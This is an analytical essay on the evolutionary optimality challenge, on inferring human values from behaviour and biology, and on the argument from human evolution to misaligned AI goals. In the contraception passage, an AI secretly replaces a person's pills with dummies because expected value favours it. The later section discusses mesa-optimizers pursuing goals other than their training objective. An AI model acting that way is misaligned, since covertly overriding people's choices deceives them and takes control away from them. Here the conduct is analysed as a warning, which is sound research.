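An earlier form of the idea is Algernon's law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", which becomes more intelligent after surgery and then loses that intelligence. Yudkowsky (1996) wrote in *Algernon's Law* that "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple change made people much cleverer without reducing their fitness, a mutation would probably have produced it long ago.

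The programmer Hal Finney (2002) was not convinced. Humans have had about a million years, or perhaps 50,000 generations, to evolve their intelligence. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many in about six years. With so few human generations, selection may have missed some simple improvements. Bostrom and Sandberg's version allows for this, since it is a question with several possible answers. The law is also only about fitness, so even if it is true, a person might gladly accept the disadvantage in fitness.

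They do need to know what the disadvantage is. Suppose that a pill improves long-term memory, that the body could easily make something similar, and that a good memory was as useful to hunters as it is to accountants. If people haven't evolved better memories, the most likely reason is that better memory lowered fitness in some other way. If nobody knows how, the unknown disadvantage may be a serious side effect. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the 2008 chapter, gives the example of "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories and which turned out to be more sensitive to pain as well.

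If the downside is something a person doesn't mind, such as burning more calories, this warning no longer applies, though the pill could still fail for an unrelated reason.

Anyone who tries to answer the challenge will end up in one of four positions, and Bostrom and Sandberg have advice for each.

1. They can't think of a plausible explanation. They should be very cautious and watch for subtle side effects, unless long experience or animal experiments suggest that the change is safe.
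2. They find a plausible explanation, and it implies that the change would do harm. They should expect it to fail or backfire, and leave the trait alone.
3. They find a plausible explanation of why people would lack the trait even if it were good for them. Evolution then gives them no special reason to hold back, though they still need to test the change in the ordinary way.
4. They find several plausible explanations that conflict. If the change looks good on all of them, they can go ahead. Otherwise they can weigh the odds, look for more evidence, or try something else.

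### From enhancements to desires

To apply the challenge to a desire, we ask why people don't already want something more, or less, if that would be better. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a forum post about ways of thinking better, is a precedent for using the challenge outside medicine. The table applies the challenge to four changes. The last is Bostrom and Sandberg's own example, an imaginary drug that makes people more compassionate.

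| Proposed change | Likely cost to our ancestors | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want less sweet food | Too little energy in hard times | Changed trade-offs | Go ahead, if food is reliable |
| Want few children | Fewer descendants | Value discordance | No hidden cost to fear; decide on other grounds |
| Feel less anxious | More missed dangers | Changed trade-offs and value discordance | Go ahead, after checking what the anxiety is about |
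| Feel more compassion | Weaker threats, spared enemies, unreturned help | Value discordance | Good for society, perhaps costly for the person |

The sweet tooth is the easy case. It helped people through shortages, but someone who lives near a supermarket loses almost nothing by wanting less sugar. That wouldn't be true in a famine. The conclusion also applies only to the craving, not to every diet that might follow from reducing it, since being underweight is dangerous too.

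Having few children obviously lowers fitness, because it means having fewer descendants. That explains why evolution didn't favor small families, without supposing that they have some hidden defect. But it doesn't show that a small family is a good idea. Bostrom and Sandberg also distinguish what is good for an individual from what is good for society, and a choice that passes the challenge for a couple can still cause problems for their country. A couple may be happier with one child, but a country of such couples has fewer workers to pay for pensions.

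Anxiety leads to the fourth result, because there are two plausible explanations of why people feel so much of it. It may be a response to dangers that are still real, or evolution may have set it at a level that suited a more dangerous world, regardless of how unpleasant it is. There is some evidence that low anxiety increases the risk of fatal accidents, as one would expect. William Lee and colleagues followed people born in Britain in 1946 and found that about 0.1% of those whose teachers had rated them highly anxious at 13 died in accidents by 25, compared with about 0.7% of the others. Very few people died in either group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Someone who wants to be calmer can reduce this risk directly, for example by wearing a seat belt.

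The compassion drug is the most interesting case because the body could presumably make a similar chemical itself. If the body doesn't make more of it, extra compassion probably lowered fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that compassionate people were worse at threatening savage retaliation, spared enemies who later came back, and gave more help than they received. These are largely the effects that make compassion attractive to everyone else. So they conclude that the drug passes the check as a way to benefit society, and would have passed even among hunter-gatherers.

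That conclusion is a little too quick, because whether the drug is worth its drawbacks depends on who else takes it. A person who takes it alone may lose out while their neighbours gain. If a whole village takes it, the village may no longer be able to deter a neighbouring village.

### How the medical examples turned out

Four of the chapter's medical examples have since had a reasonable test. They show what can go wrong when the method's inventors use it, but they are not a fair sample. Bostrom and Sandberg chose them to explain the method, and Bostrom and colleagues warn readers not to treat their examples as a list of favourites.

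**Appetite.** The chapter argued that many people's natural appetite and body fat are too high for a world of plentiful food, so reducing them could improve health. In 2021 Bostrom and colleagues still described success in this area as limited. That year John Wilding and colleagues reported a trial of semaglutide, a drug that imitates the appetite-reducing gut hormone GLP-1, in 1,961 overweight or obese adults. Those on the drug lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Michael Lincoff and colleagues then tested it on 17,604 overweight or obese people with heart disease. Over about 40 months, 6.5% of those on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0% on placebo.

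This fits the reasoning well. The body breaks down its own GLP-1 within minutes, while semaglutide lasts for days. Selection could probably have made the hormone last longer, but an ancestor with less appetite would have struggled when food ran out. The prediction should still get only a modest score. In a later analysis of Lincoff's trial, slimmer waists accounted for only about a third of the benefit, so the drug probably protects the heart in other ways too. About 17% of people taking semaglutide stopped because of side effects, twice as many as on placebo.

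The same argument would also have supported using rimonabant, an appetite suppressant that went on sale in Europe in 2006. Robin Christensen and colleagues pooled four trials of it in 2007 and found that people taking it were 2.5 times as likely as those on placebo to stop because of depressed mood. European regulators suspended it in 2008, the year Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter came out. They had correctly said that their method could not show which way of reducing appetite was safest. They also guessed that making people dislike unhealthy food might work better than reducing appetite in general, but semaglutide largely does the latter.

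**Aspirin.** Fast clotting was valuable when people were often wounded, but clots also cause heart attacks and strokes. Since wounds are now rarer, Bostrom and Sandberg thought low-dose aspirin, which reduces clotting, could be beneficial. They cited 2002 guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force.

Large trials in 2018 were disappointing. One, ASCEND, gave aspirin or placebo to 15,480 people with diabetes but no known cardiovascular disease. Over about seven years, for every 1,000 people on aspirin, 11 fewer had a serious vascular event such as a heart attack, but 9 more had a major bleed. Another, ASPREE, gave aspirin to healthy older people and found that it didn't help them live longer without dementia or disability. In 2022 the Task Force recommended against starting aspirin at 60 or over to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. For people aged 40 to 59 at higher risk, it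 left the decision to them and their doctors.

Fewer people smoked and more took statins, so aspirin had fewer heart attacks to prevent. But the reasoning was also incomplete, because Bostrom and Sandberg noticed that one benefit of clotting had shrunk and didn't check the others. They mentioned stomach irritation as an incidental side effect, but bleeding is a direct result of reduced clotting, and people in safe countries still get ulcers and burst blood vessels in the brain. Knowing whether the best amount of clotting has risen or fallen also doesn't tell anyone how much to change it. Doctors still prescribe aspirin to many people who have already had a heart attack, because for them a much larger benefit usually outweighs the bleeding. The 2021 version of the chapter leaves the example out.

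Bostrom and Sandberg used the appendix as their example of selection getting stuck, treating it as a harmful leftover with a limited role in the immune system. In 2007 William Parker and colleagues had proposed that it shelters useful gut bacteria, which can repopulate the bowel after severe diarrhoea. Heather Smith and colleagues later compared 533 mammal species and estimated that an appendix had evolved separately about 30 to 40 times and disappeared at most 12 times, which is hard to explain if the appendix is only a case of selection getting stuck.

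The factual claims in this case turned out to be wrong, or at least much less certain. A change can be trapped in the way Bostrom and Sandberg described only if completing it would raise fitness, and losing the appendix may not have raised it. Their conclusion could still be partly right for a different reason, because people with clean water and good hospitals have less need of a reserve of bacteria. They also mentioned evidence that removal might protect against ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. In ACCURE, a trial of about 200 people whose colitis was in remission, 36% of those who had their appendix out relapsed within a year, compared with 56% of the others. This supports the operation for some patients with colitis, but not for healthy people.

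**Brain genes.** The chapter cited two 2005 papers by Bruce Lahn's group as evidence that some useful variants may still be spreading. The papers reported that variants of *Microcephalin* and *ASPM*, two genes involved in brain growth, arose about 37,000 and 5,800 years ago respectively and had been under strong recent selection. Other geneticists replied that population growth and migration could produce similar patterns, and that *ASPM* didn't stand out from the rest of the genome. Follow-up studies found no link between the variants and brain size. In 2007 Lahn's group and others tested about 2,400 people and found no link with intelligence either.

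Bostrom and Sandberg's rule was that if a variant has a desirable effect and is spreading because of selection, but arose too recently to have spread far, then there is a good answer to the challenge against giving it to people. That reasoning still holds, but neither gene has turned out to be a good example of it. Bostrom and Sandberg could have avoided this mistake, since much of the criticism appeared before their chapter did. The 2021 version still cites both papers as evidence of strong selection.

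### Is evolution anything like an engineer?

In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011), Powell and Buchanan reject the idea that nature is a master engineer. They argue that selection works under severe constraints and often realises human values badly, and that deliberate genetic modification could do better with less suffering. The journal version, also from 2011, objects that methods like Bostrom and Sandberg's overestimate how well evolution optimises. It also objects that these methods use the reason a trait evolved to predict what will happen if we change it, which can be misleading. Powell and Buchanan would instead look at how causes interact as an organism develops.

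Bostrom and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that they compare evolution to a great engineer to find where the comparison fails. If they overrate evolution, they will suspect hidden drawbacks that don't exist and be too cautious. An enhancement that passes this strict test should therefore inspire more confidence.

This is a good reply, but it deals only with false alarms. In its clearest errors, over aspirin and the appendix, the method was too permissive. Bostrom and Sandberg had an incomplete list of what clotting does and a doubtful history of the appendix, and respect for evolution's skill would not have corrected either. False alarms can also do harm, since someone may refuse a treatment that would have helped them.

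The aspirin case also supports Powell and Buchanan's second objection, because the deciding fact was what clotting does in a body today. Bostrom and colleagues accept that someone who understood all the relevant genes and chemistry would not need the challenge. They recommend it as a supplement to clinical trials when that understanding is missing. It is certainly missing for desires, since nobody can trace how the wish for status arises as a brain develops.

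The New Atlantis, which is wary of enhancement, objects that Buchanan exaggerates how haphazard evolution is. Many genes have stayed stable for a very long time, and new traits often come from small changes in how they interact. The journal compares biology to society as conservatives see it, where old customs carry wisdom that reformers don't understand. The stability does suggest that most changes to those genes do harm. But harm here means leaving fewer descendants, so a stable gene may still make people miserable.

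### Can't a clever person always find an answer?

The three kinds of answer are so broad that a determined enthusiast can nearly always find some way the world has changed, and can appeal to value discordance if that fails. The appendix shows that even a careful answer can rest on a story that is merely plausible.

Suppose that one in ten proposed changes is good. If people find an answer for 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, about 31% of the changes that pass are good, which is about three times the original rate. If they are so inventive that they find answers for 95% of the good changes and 90% of the bad ones, only about 10.5% of the changes that pass are good, so passing is almost no evidence that a change is good.

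The best protection is to derive from the answer a prediction that could turn out to be false. If people have large appetites because food used to run out, those with small appetites should do badly in famines and well when food is plentiful. A person who says that anxiety no longer protects them should expect that, among people like them, the calm ones have no more accidents than the nervous ones. It also helps to ask a sceptic to invent an answer that implies the change would do harm. If that answer is just as good, the person is in the fourth position and shouldn't behave as if they were in the third.

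### Why should the existing trait get the benefit of the doubt?

Bostrom and colleagues compare their method to Chesterton's fence. In G. K. Chesterton's example, a reformer wants to remove a fence because he can't see its use, and a wiser person won't let him until he can. But somebody put up the fence for a reason, while a desire may be a by-product or an accident. So even a careful search for a desire's purpose may fail, because the desire may not have one.

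People also tend to prefer things as they are simply because they are used to them. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a reversal test for this bias. If someone thinks that less of a trait would be bad and that more of it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount happens to be best. For example, a defender of human anxiety who wouldn't want everyone to be 10% more anxious has to explain why today's level is right.

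Selection can supply part of that explanation. If anxiety has been under selection for a long time, its usual level may be close to the best one for fitness in past conditions, and raising or lowering it would then have reduced fitness. This is a decent reason to expect side effects from a large change. It doesn't show that the level is best for an anxious person now, so the defender still needs an argument about that person's welfare.

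Bostrom and Sandberg give existing traits fairly little benefit of the doubt. When there is no good answer, they advise caution, but strong evidence from trials can outweigh that caution. How much caution makes sense also depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. Someone who wonders whether they would be happier wanting less sugar can cut down for a month and see. Parents who alter an embryo's genes make the decision for a child who can't reverse it, and perhaps for that child's descendants.

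## Using evolution to infer what people value

An AI system that plans someone's travel or manages their money needs a description of what they want, and hardly anyone can write a complete one. Value learning means building a system that infers what people value from their behaviour, words or biology. Evolution shaped many human desires, so it may offer clues to what people value. But a system that treated what natural selection favoured as what people want would work against them.

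### Working backwards from choices

The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. It starts with a person's behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, such as a point for winning at chess, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The program picks a possible reward, calculates what someone pursuing it would do, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the reward.

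Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s. The largest real-world use Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

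People don't always pick the option they like best, so most versions of the method allow for random error. A common rule makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to

exp(β × value of the option)

where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is zero they choose at random, and if it is large they nearly always pick the best option. Suppose a commuter takes the scenic road on 88 mornings out of 100 and the motorway on the other 12. Then β times the difference in value is ln(88/12), or about 2. She may like the scenic road 2 units more and have a β of 1, or like it 4 units more and have a β of 0.5. The arithmetic also works if she likes the motorway 2 units more and has a β of −1, meaning that she reliably picks the road she likes less.

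Researchers usually exclude the last possibility by assuming that β is positive. Some ambiguity remains even then. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that many rewards fit even perfect data on an expert's behaviour equally well. For example, adding 5 points for entering a park and subtracting 5 for leaving it doesn't change the recommended routes for anyone whose trips start and end outside the park. This is fairly harmless, because an assistant would give the same advice with either reward. The bigger danger is a wrong assumption about how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard method can find a reward to fit any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, but that this reward need not be the person's own if the assumption about how people choose is false.

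### Telling goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward, which is what the person wants, and a hidden planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward could explain that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

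The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the shortest:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and chooses perfectly.
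- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which every correct explanation has to reproduce anyway. A realistic explanation needs more, because its planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under the usual version of the simplicity rule, each extra binary digit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, so an explanation only 20 digits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less likely.

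A worse problem is that any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and their planner pursues the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel out, so the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour, and it is barely longer than the original.

The mirror-image result holds for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer than absurd ones, citing as evidence that people disagree about what is rational and even change their own minds about it. They compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since getting from what someone does to what would be good for them takes extra assumptions. They call these "normative assumptions", and people evidently share some, because they often agree about when a friend is making a mistake.

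### The person who uses contraception

Suppose an AI system observes that someone consistently uses contraception and considers three explanations. It starts with a probability for each (the prior), multiplies it by the chance of the behaviour if that explanation is true (the likelihood), and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
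| Wants many descendants and chooses well | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Wants intimacy and few children | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Wants many descendants but chooses badly | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 40% |

One observation nearly eliminates the first explanation. A second, equally informative one reduces its probability to about 0.01% and leaves the other two at 60% and 40%. Further observations will not change those two probabilities as long as both explanations predict what is observed equally well.

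Asking the person, or explaining how contraception works and seeing if they stop, would separate the two explanations if the mistake were specific, such as believing that the pill is a fertility treatment. Someone who knows what the pill does and keeps taking it isn't making that mistake. But "chooses badly" is vague enough to cover someone who ignores good information and misreports their own wishes, and it then predicts the same answers as the second explanation.

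The remaining 40% chance that the person wants many descendants could still change what the system does. Suppose it could secretly replace the pills with dummies, which would benefit a person who wants many descendants by 10 units and harm anyone else by 5. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 unit, so a system that maximised expected value would make the switch. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly warn that a machine designed to serve an irrational person's goals has a reason to take control away from them.

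A system that assumed fitness was everyone's true goal would do even worse. It would drop the second explanation and give the third a probability of about 97%. Random error couldn't explain the behaviour, because a person choosing at random each day would take the pill only about half the time. The system would have to conclude that someone who takes it on 99 days out of 100 is systematically choosing the worse option, and that this person is good at remembering pills and collecting prescriptions but very bad at pursuing their only goal.

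The system would also classify most of modern life as foolish. By its standard, a Swedish couple who stop at two children would be making a mistake, since larger families there left more descendants. So would a couple who adopt a stranger's baby, a nun, and nearly every man who has never tried to donate sperm. The system could accurately predict how all these people behave and still be wrong about what any of them wanted.

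### Learning from people who choose imperfectly

Recent work relaxes the assumption that people choose well. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending whatever the viewer chose last time. If the viewer's choices lose 50 points in total over 1,000 evenings, the observer's recommendations lose at most 51.

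But the observer can't learn the viewer's full preferences this way. If the viewer watches only thrillers, the observer can tell that thrillers are their favourite, but not whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably work this out. The observer can do better if the viewer keeps making random errors of the kind β describes, because the viewer then picks less-liked films in proportion to how much they like them. This works only if the observer knows β and the viewer's own estimates approach the truth.

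Both results assume that people eventually learn what is good for them, so they don't apply to someone who wants descendants but never learns how to get them. The assumption is reasonable for films, where feedback comes within two hours, but weaker for marriages and careers, which most people try only a few times. Robson's small-sample problem therefore also affects an observer trying to infer what people value.

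*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring what people value from their other values as well as their behaviour. Suppose we know that the person using contraception values her work, her sleep and being able to help one child through university. A wish for few children follows fairly naturally from these values. If she instead wants many descendants, each of them has to be explained as a separate confusion. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that a person's values mostly make sense together. But the assumption is mild, and people make it about one another all the time.

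### Evolution as a starting point

Knowledge of evolution can improve the prior. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into those shared with other mammals, the products of human cognition, and the results of several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part, they use a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An AI system that started with this list would need fewer examples to learn what a particular person values, and so would have fewer chances to do damage while learning.

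One of their examples is a household robot that serves the family dog for dinner because it has correctly worked out that the dog is nutritious. A robot that expected people to form attachments and grieve when they lose them would at least suspect that the dog was more than food. Sarma and Hay don't claim that mammalian values are the same as human values. In a follow-up paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), such lists are only a starting point for the system to refine by watching people and interacting with them.

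The list can make a large difference to the contraception example. It includes lust and care but no desire for many descendants, as one would expect if selection mostly worked through proxies. Suppose the system therefore lowers its prior that the person wants many descendants and chooses well from 0.5 to 0.07, and its prior that they want many descendants and choose badly from 0.2 to 0.03. It gives the remaining 0.9 to wanting intimacy and few children. After the same observation, the probability that the person wants many descendants and chooses badly is about 3% instead of 40%. Switching the pills would now have an expected loss of about 4.5 units, so the system leaves them alone. These priors are invented, and no behaviour has confirmed them, but they show how biology can help the system when it can't learn more by watching the person for longer.

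Evolution can also suggest which cues a desire responds to. Data on someone drinking lemonade can't show a system whether they want sweetness or energy, because in lemonade, as in ripe fruit, the two come together. The tongue has a receptor for sweetness, which suggests that sweetness is the cue, and the system can test this by offering a diet drink. Similarly, the cue for sexual aversion between siblings is living together in childhood, so a system should predict the same aversion between adopted siblings.

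Biology is also useful for modelling the planner. If someone runs from a harmless noise, an observer who assumes that people choose well might conclude that they enjoy running, but one who knows that selection favours oversensitive alarms can infer that they want to be safe. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more ambitious version, which would reinterpret people's biases as good choices for the ancestral environment, given their limited ability to compute. They object that this would be very hard in practice and that it assumes human goals roughly match evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". The second objection doesn't apply to the more modest version, which uses evolution to explain the false alarm without claiming that the person wants descendants.

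Sarma and Hay are probably too optimistic about how far a shared mammalian foundation can resolve disagreements. They imagine two friends choosing a restaurant, where one wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second really wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. Some conflicts may be like this, but two people who each want the higher rank can't both have it, however well a machine understands them.

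### From rewards to values

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers an account of how people get from the seven systems to valuing things like honesty or a tidy kitchen. It uses reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which arrives at a particular moment, and value, which is the reward someone can expect from a situation and whatever follows it. Selection shaped what people find rewarding. As people learn which situations lead to reward, they form concepts for those situations and attach good or bad feelings to them. The paper defines human values as the concepts that carry such feelings, and people can go on valuing them after the original reward has gone.

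The feelings can spread to situations only distantly related to what first caused them. A person who fears snakes may start refusing trips to the zoo, and then become anxious whenever someone might suggest one.

Sotala prefers this definition to a list of choices because choices can differ from what people want. In one experiment, children could point at a tray of two treats or a tray of five, and received the tray they had not pointed at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five even though they understood the rule. A system that relied only on their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Sotala suggests that an AI system should first find out what a person finds rewarding, then map the feelings attached to their concepts. The system would also check whether the person, given their present values, would approve of its plans, a check that would rule out switching the pills.

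Studying people's feelings provides evidence that their behaviour alone doesn't, but treating those feelings as values still requires an assumption. The brain has partly separate processes for wanting and liking, and a person can crave a drug without enjoying it. Sotala gives priority to liking, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what serves as reward in people. One answer is the inborn signal from things such as food, sex and injury. But then love and science are only ways of getting more of the signal, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. Another answer is achieving one's goals, such as proving a theorem. This doesn't explain how people acquire those goals, since learning a new goal seems to require already having something to aim at.

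De Font-Reaulx's own answer is that inborn signals are evidence about what is valuable, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. Suppose a mouse learns by a rule like the one Singh's simulated creatures used. If it hears a sound with a value of 0 and then gets cheese with a reward of 1, the value of the sound rises. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the mouse's brain takes the 1 as evidence that cheese is good, but the mouse isn't aiming at the signal itself. A person can also discount a signal they know is misleading. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

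This account describes well how people can resist a craving, and it allows for mismatch. De Font-Reaulx notes that if the signal is consistently misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food, the learner may never arrive at the right values. The account doesn't imply that the signals are evidence about fitness and that people are therefore really aiming at fitness. It defines value by its role in guiding a person's mind, and allows that someone might aim at holiness even if nothing is holy.

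### How much is inherited?

An evolutionary prior is more informative if people inherit specific values than if they inherit only a few simple rewards. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner defend a version of the second view called shard theory. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes values as influences on decisions, created by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard" that favours friendship in similar situations.

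Pope and Turner argue that genes can't easily attach fear directly to an abstract idea such as death, because each brain learns that idea for itself and its location in the brain isn't predictable. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in 2022 that this was too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He argued that genes only have to guide the brain's development in ways that worked for earlier generations, as they do for the spine, and don't need to locate anything in the finished brain. He also cited evidence that political, religious and moral values are partly heritable. A 2015 review of twin studies by Tinca Polderman and colleagues found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits.

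Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences. It doesn't measure how far genes cause a trait, and Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, object to reading it as the share of a trait due to nature rather than nurture. Genes are the reason people have two arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low, because most people with fewer than two lost one in an accident. Political values could be quite heritable even if there were no genes for politics. If some people inherit a stronger dislike of unfamiliar situations, the same experiences may lead them to different political views than other people.

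Miller's figures are therefore compatible with shard theory, and Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50% himself. He and Miller disagree about how genes have their effect. An experiment by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka suggests something in between. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory watched edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of either a toy snake or some flowers. They learned to fear the snake but not the flowers. The monkeys had to learn the fear, as shard theory would predict, but they learned to fear some things much more readily than others, which fits Miller's view better.

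In *Shard Theory*, a pseudonymous assessment, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that shard theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning but neglects top-down influences. The doughnut case is an example, because reading a label changed what the person wanted before any reward or punishment. An AI system that relied only on a record of past rewards would miss such changes.

### Where the normative claim gets in

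It is descriptive to say that people probably care about food, safety and company, that a sweet tooth responds to sweetness, or that anxious people overreact to noises. If evidence shows that one of these claims is wrong about a particular person, the system should revise the claim for that person. If the system instead uses evolution to overrule the evidence, it assumes the normative claim that people ought to want what selection favoured.

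This can happen without anyone mentioning fitness. Sarma and Hay describe desirable behaviour for an AI system as mammalian values combined with AI cognition, and suggest that the cultural part of human values may or may not develop later. Religious tolerance and many people's wish for a small family belong largely to the cultural part. It is reasonable to start with the mammalian values when predicting which values are widespread. But a system that gave them more weight because they are older would also rank rage above tolerance. A machine can understand jealousy without being jealous, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which discusses their proposal, makes the related point that aligning AI with human values doesn't mean copying human drives exactly.

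Miller raises a harder case, in which an AI system might one day predict someone's values from their genome and their relatives, but the person says they want something quite different. He suggests that the person may have outgrown their inherited tendencies through education, or that propaganda may have alienated them from their real preferences, and he leaves open which values the system should follow. The genetic prediction can't show which explanation is right, because it would be the same in both cases. Evidence of propaganda would have to come from the person's history, such as evidence that someone had lied to them.

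The word "mistake" needs the same care. Mismatch helps to explain why a man who wants to be healthy drinks two litres of lemonade a day, and so fails by his own standard. A woman who wants one child and has one is not failing by hers, even though she will have fewer descendants. A system that knows some biology might reasonably tell her that people's feelings about babies can change after they have one, and ask whether she would like to keep the option of a second. If she says no, it should renew her prescription for contraception.

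## Using human evolution to predict what trained AI systems will want

An AI system could learn exactly what people value and still not want to provide it. One common argument for expecting this starts from human evolution:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as ice cream and sex, and who often use contraception.
3. Those desires used to bring descendants, and stopped doing so reliably once technology let people satisfy them separately.
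4. Training an AI system is like selection, because it also keeps whatever scores well without anyone designing the result.
5. So a system trained on one objective may end up wanting something else, and nobody may notice until the system has new options.

"Wanting" here doesn't require feelings. A chess program wants to win in the sense that it reliably picks moves that lead to winning. Most of the dispute is about whether training is enough like natural selection to support the prediction, and how likely the predicted outcome is.

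### From "may" to "almost certainly"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its technical form. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Training usually works by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it. The trained network need not have goals, just as a bottle cap is designed to keep water in but doesn't search for ways to do so. But training might produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks the best by some standard of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its standard could differ from the one used in training.

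Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects. It might head for the doors or for the red objects, and we can't tell which from its perfect training record.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with evolution, which produced brains that pursue goals of their own, and some people decide not to have children. In a footnote, they call this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. An existence proof can support the claim that training may go wrong in this way, but not an estimate of how often it will.

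In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how its developers trained it, and that a superhuman system would kill everyone while pursuing them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used food to explain the comparison with human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented foods like Doritos. What Soares calls a "technological upgrade" turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

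Many people want children, but *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, argues that people who wanted to spread their genes would pay sperm banks, whereas sperm banks have to pay their donors. The page also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept it, because they care about their children and not about the DNA.

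The supplement also makes the argument without mentioning evolution. An AI system that learns to paint a barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might equally come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since many goals fit the same behaviour. If that is the real argument, evolution is only an example of the problem, and the argument doesn't depend on it. But ambiguity alone doesn't justify "vanishingly unlikely". That conclusion also requires that most of the goals that fit the training are bad, and that training doesn't strongly favour the good ones.

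### Does selection shape minds the way training does?

Quintin Pope, one of the two main defenders of shard theory, thinks the comparison between natural selection and AI training fails. Selection adjusts genes, which set up a brain with some inborn rewards and a way of learning. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and most of what it learned is lost when the person dies. By Pope's rough count, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. AI developers, by contrast, directly train the network they intend to use and keep the result.

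On Pope's account, a modern child who learns to want ice cream is a new training run on new data, not a mind trained in the Pleistocene and then moved to the modern world. The child starts with roughly the ancestral rewards, tastes ice cream, enjoys it and learns to want more, so the child has learned exactly what those rewards reinforce. For AI training to go wrong in the same way evolution did, a developer would have to write rewards that leave out what the developer cares about, and then train a new network on them in an environment nobody had checked.

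Pope uses ordinary probability to conclude that the human case is no evidence about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that optimisation generally produces minds with the wrong goals, and that if it does, the human result was certain. If the human result had only a 10% chance of happening otherwise, observing it should raise the 50% to about 91%. But if it had a 95% chance of happening otherwise, because of the odd way selection was arranged, observing it should raise the 50% only to about 51%.

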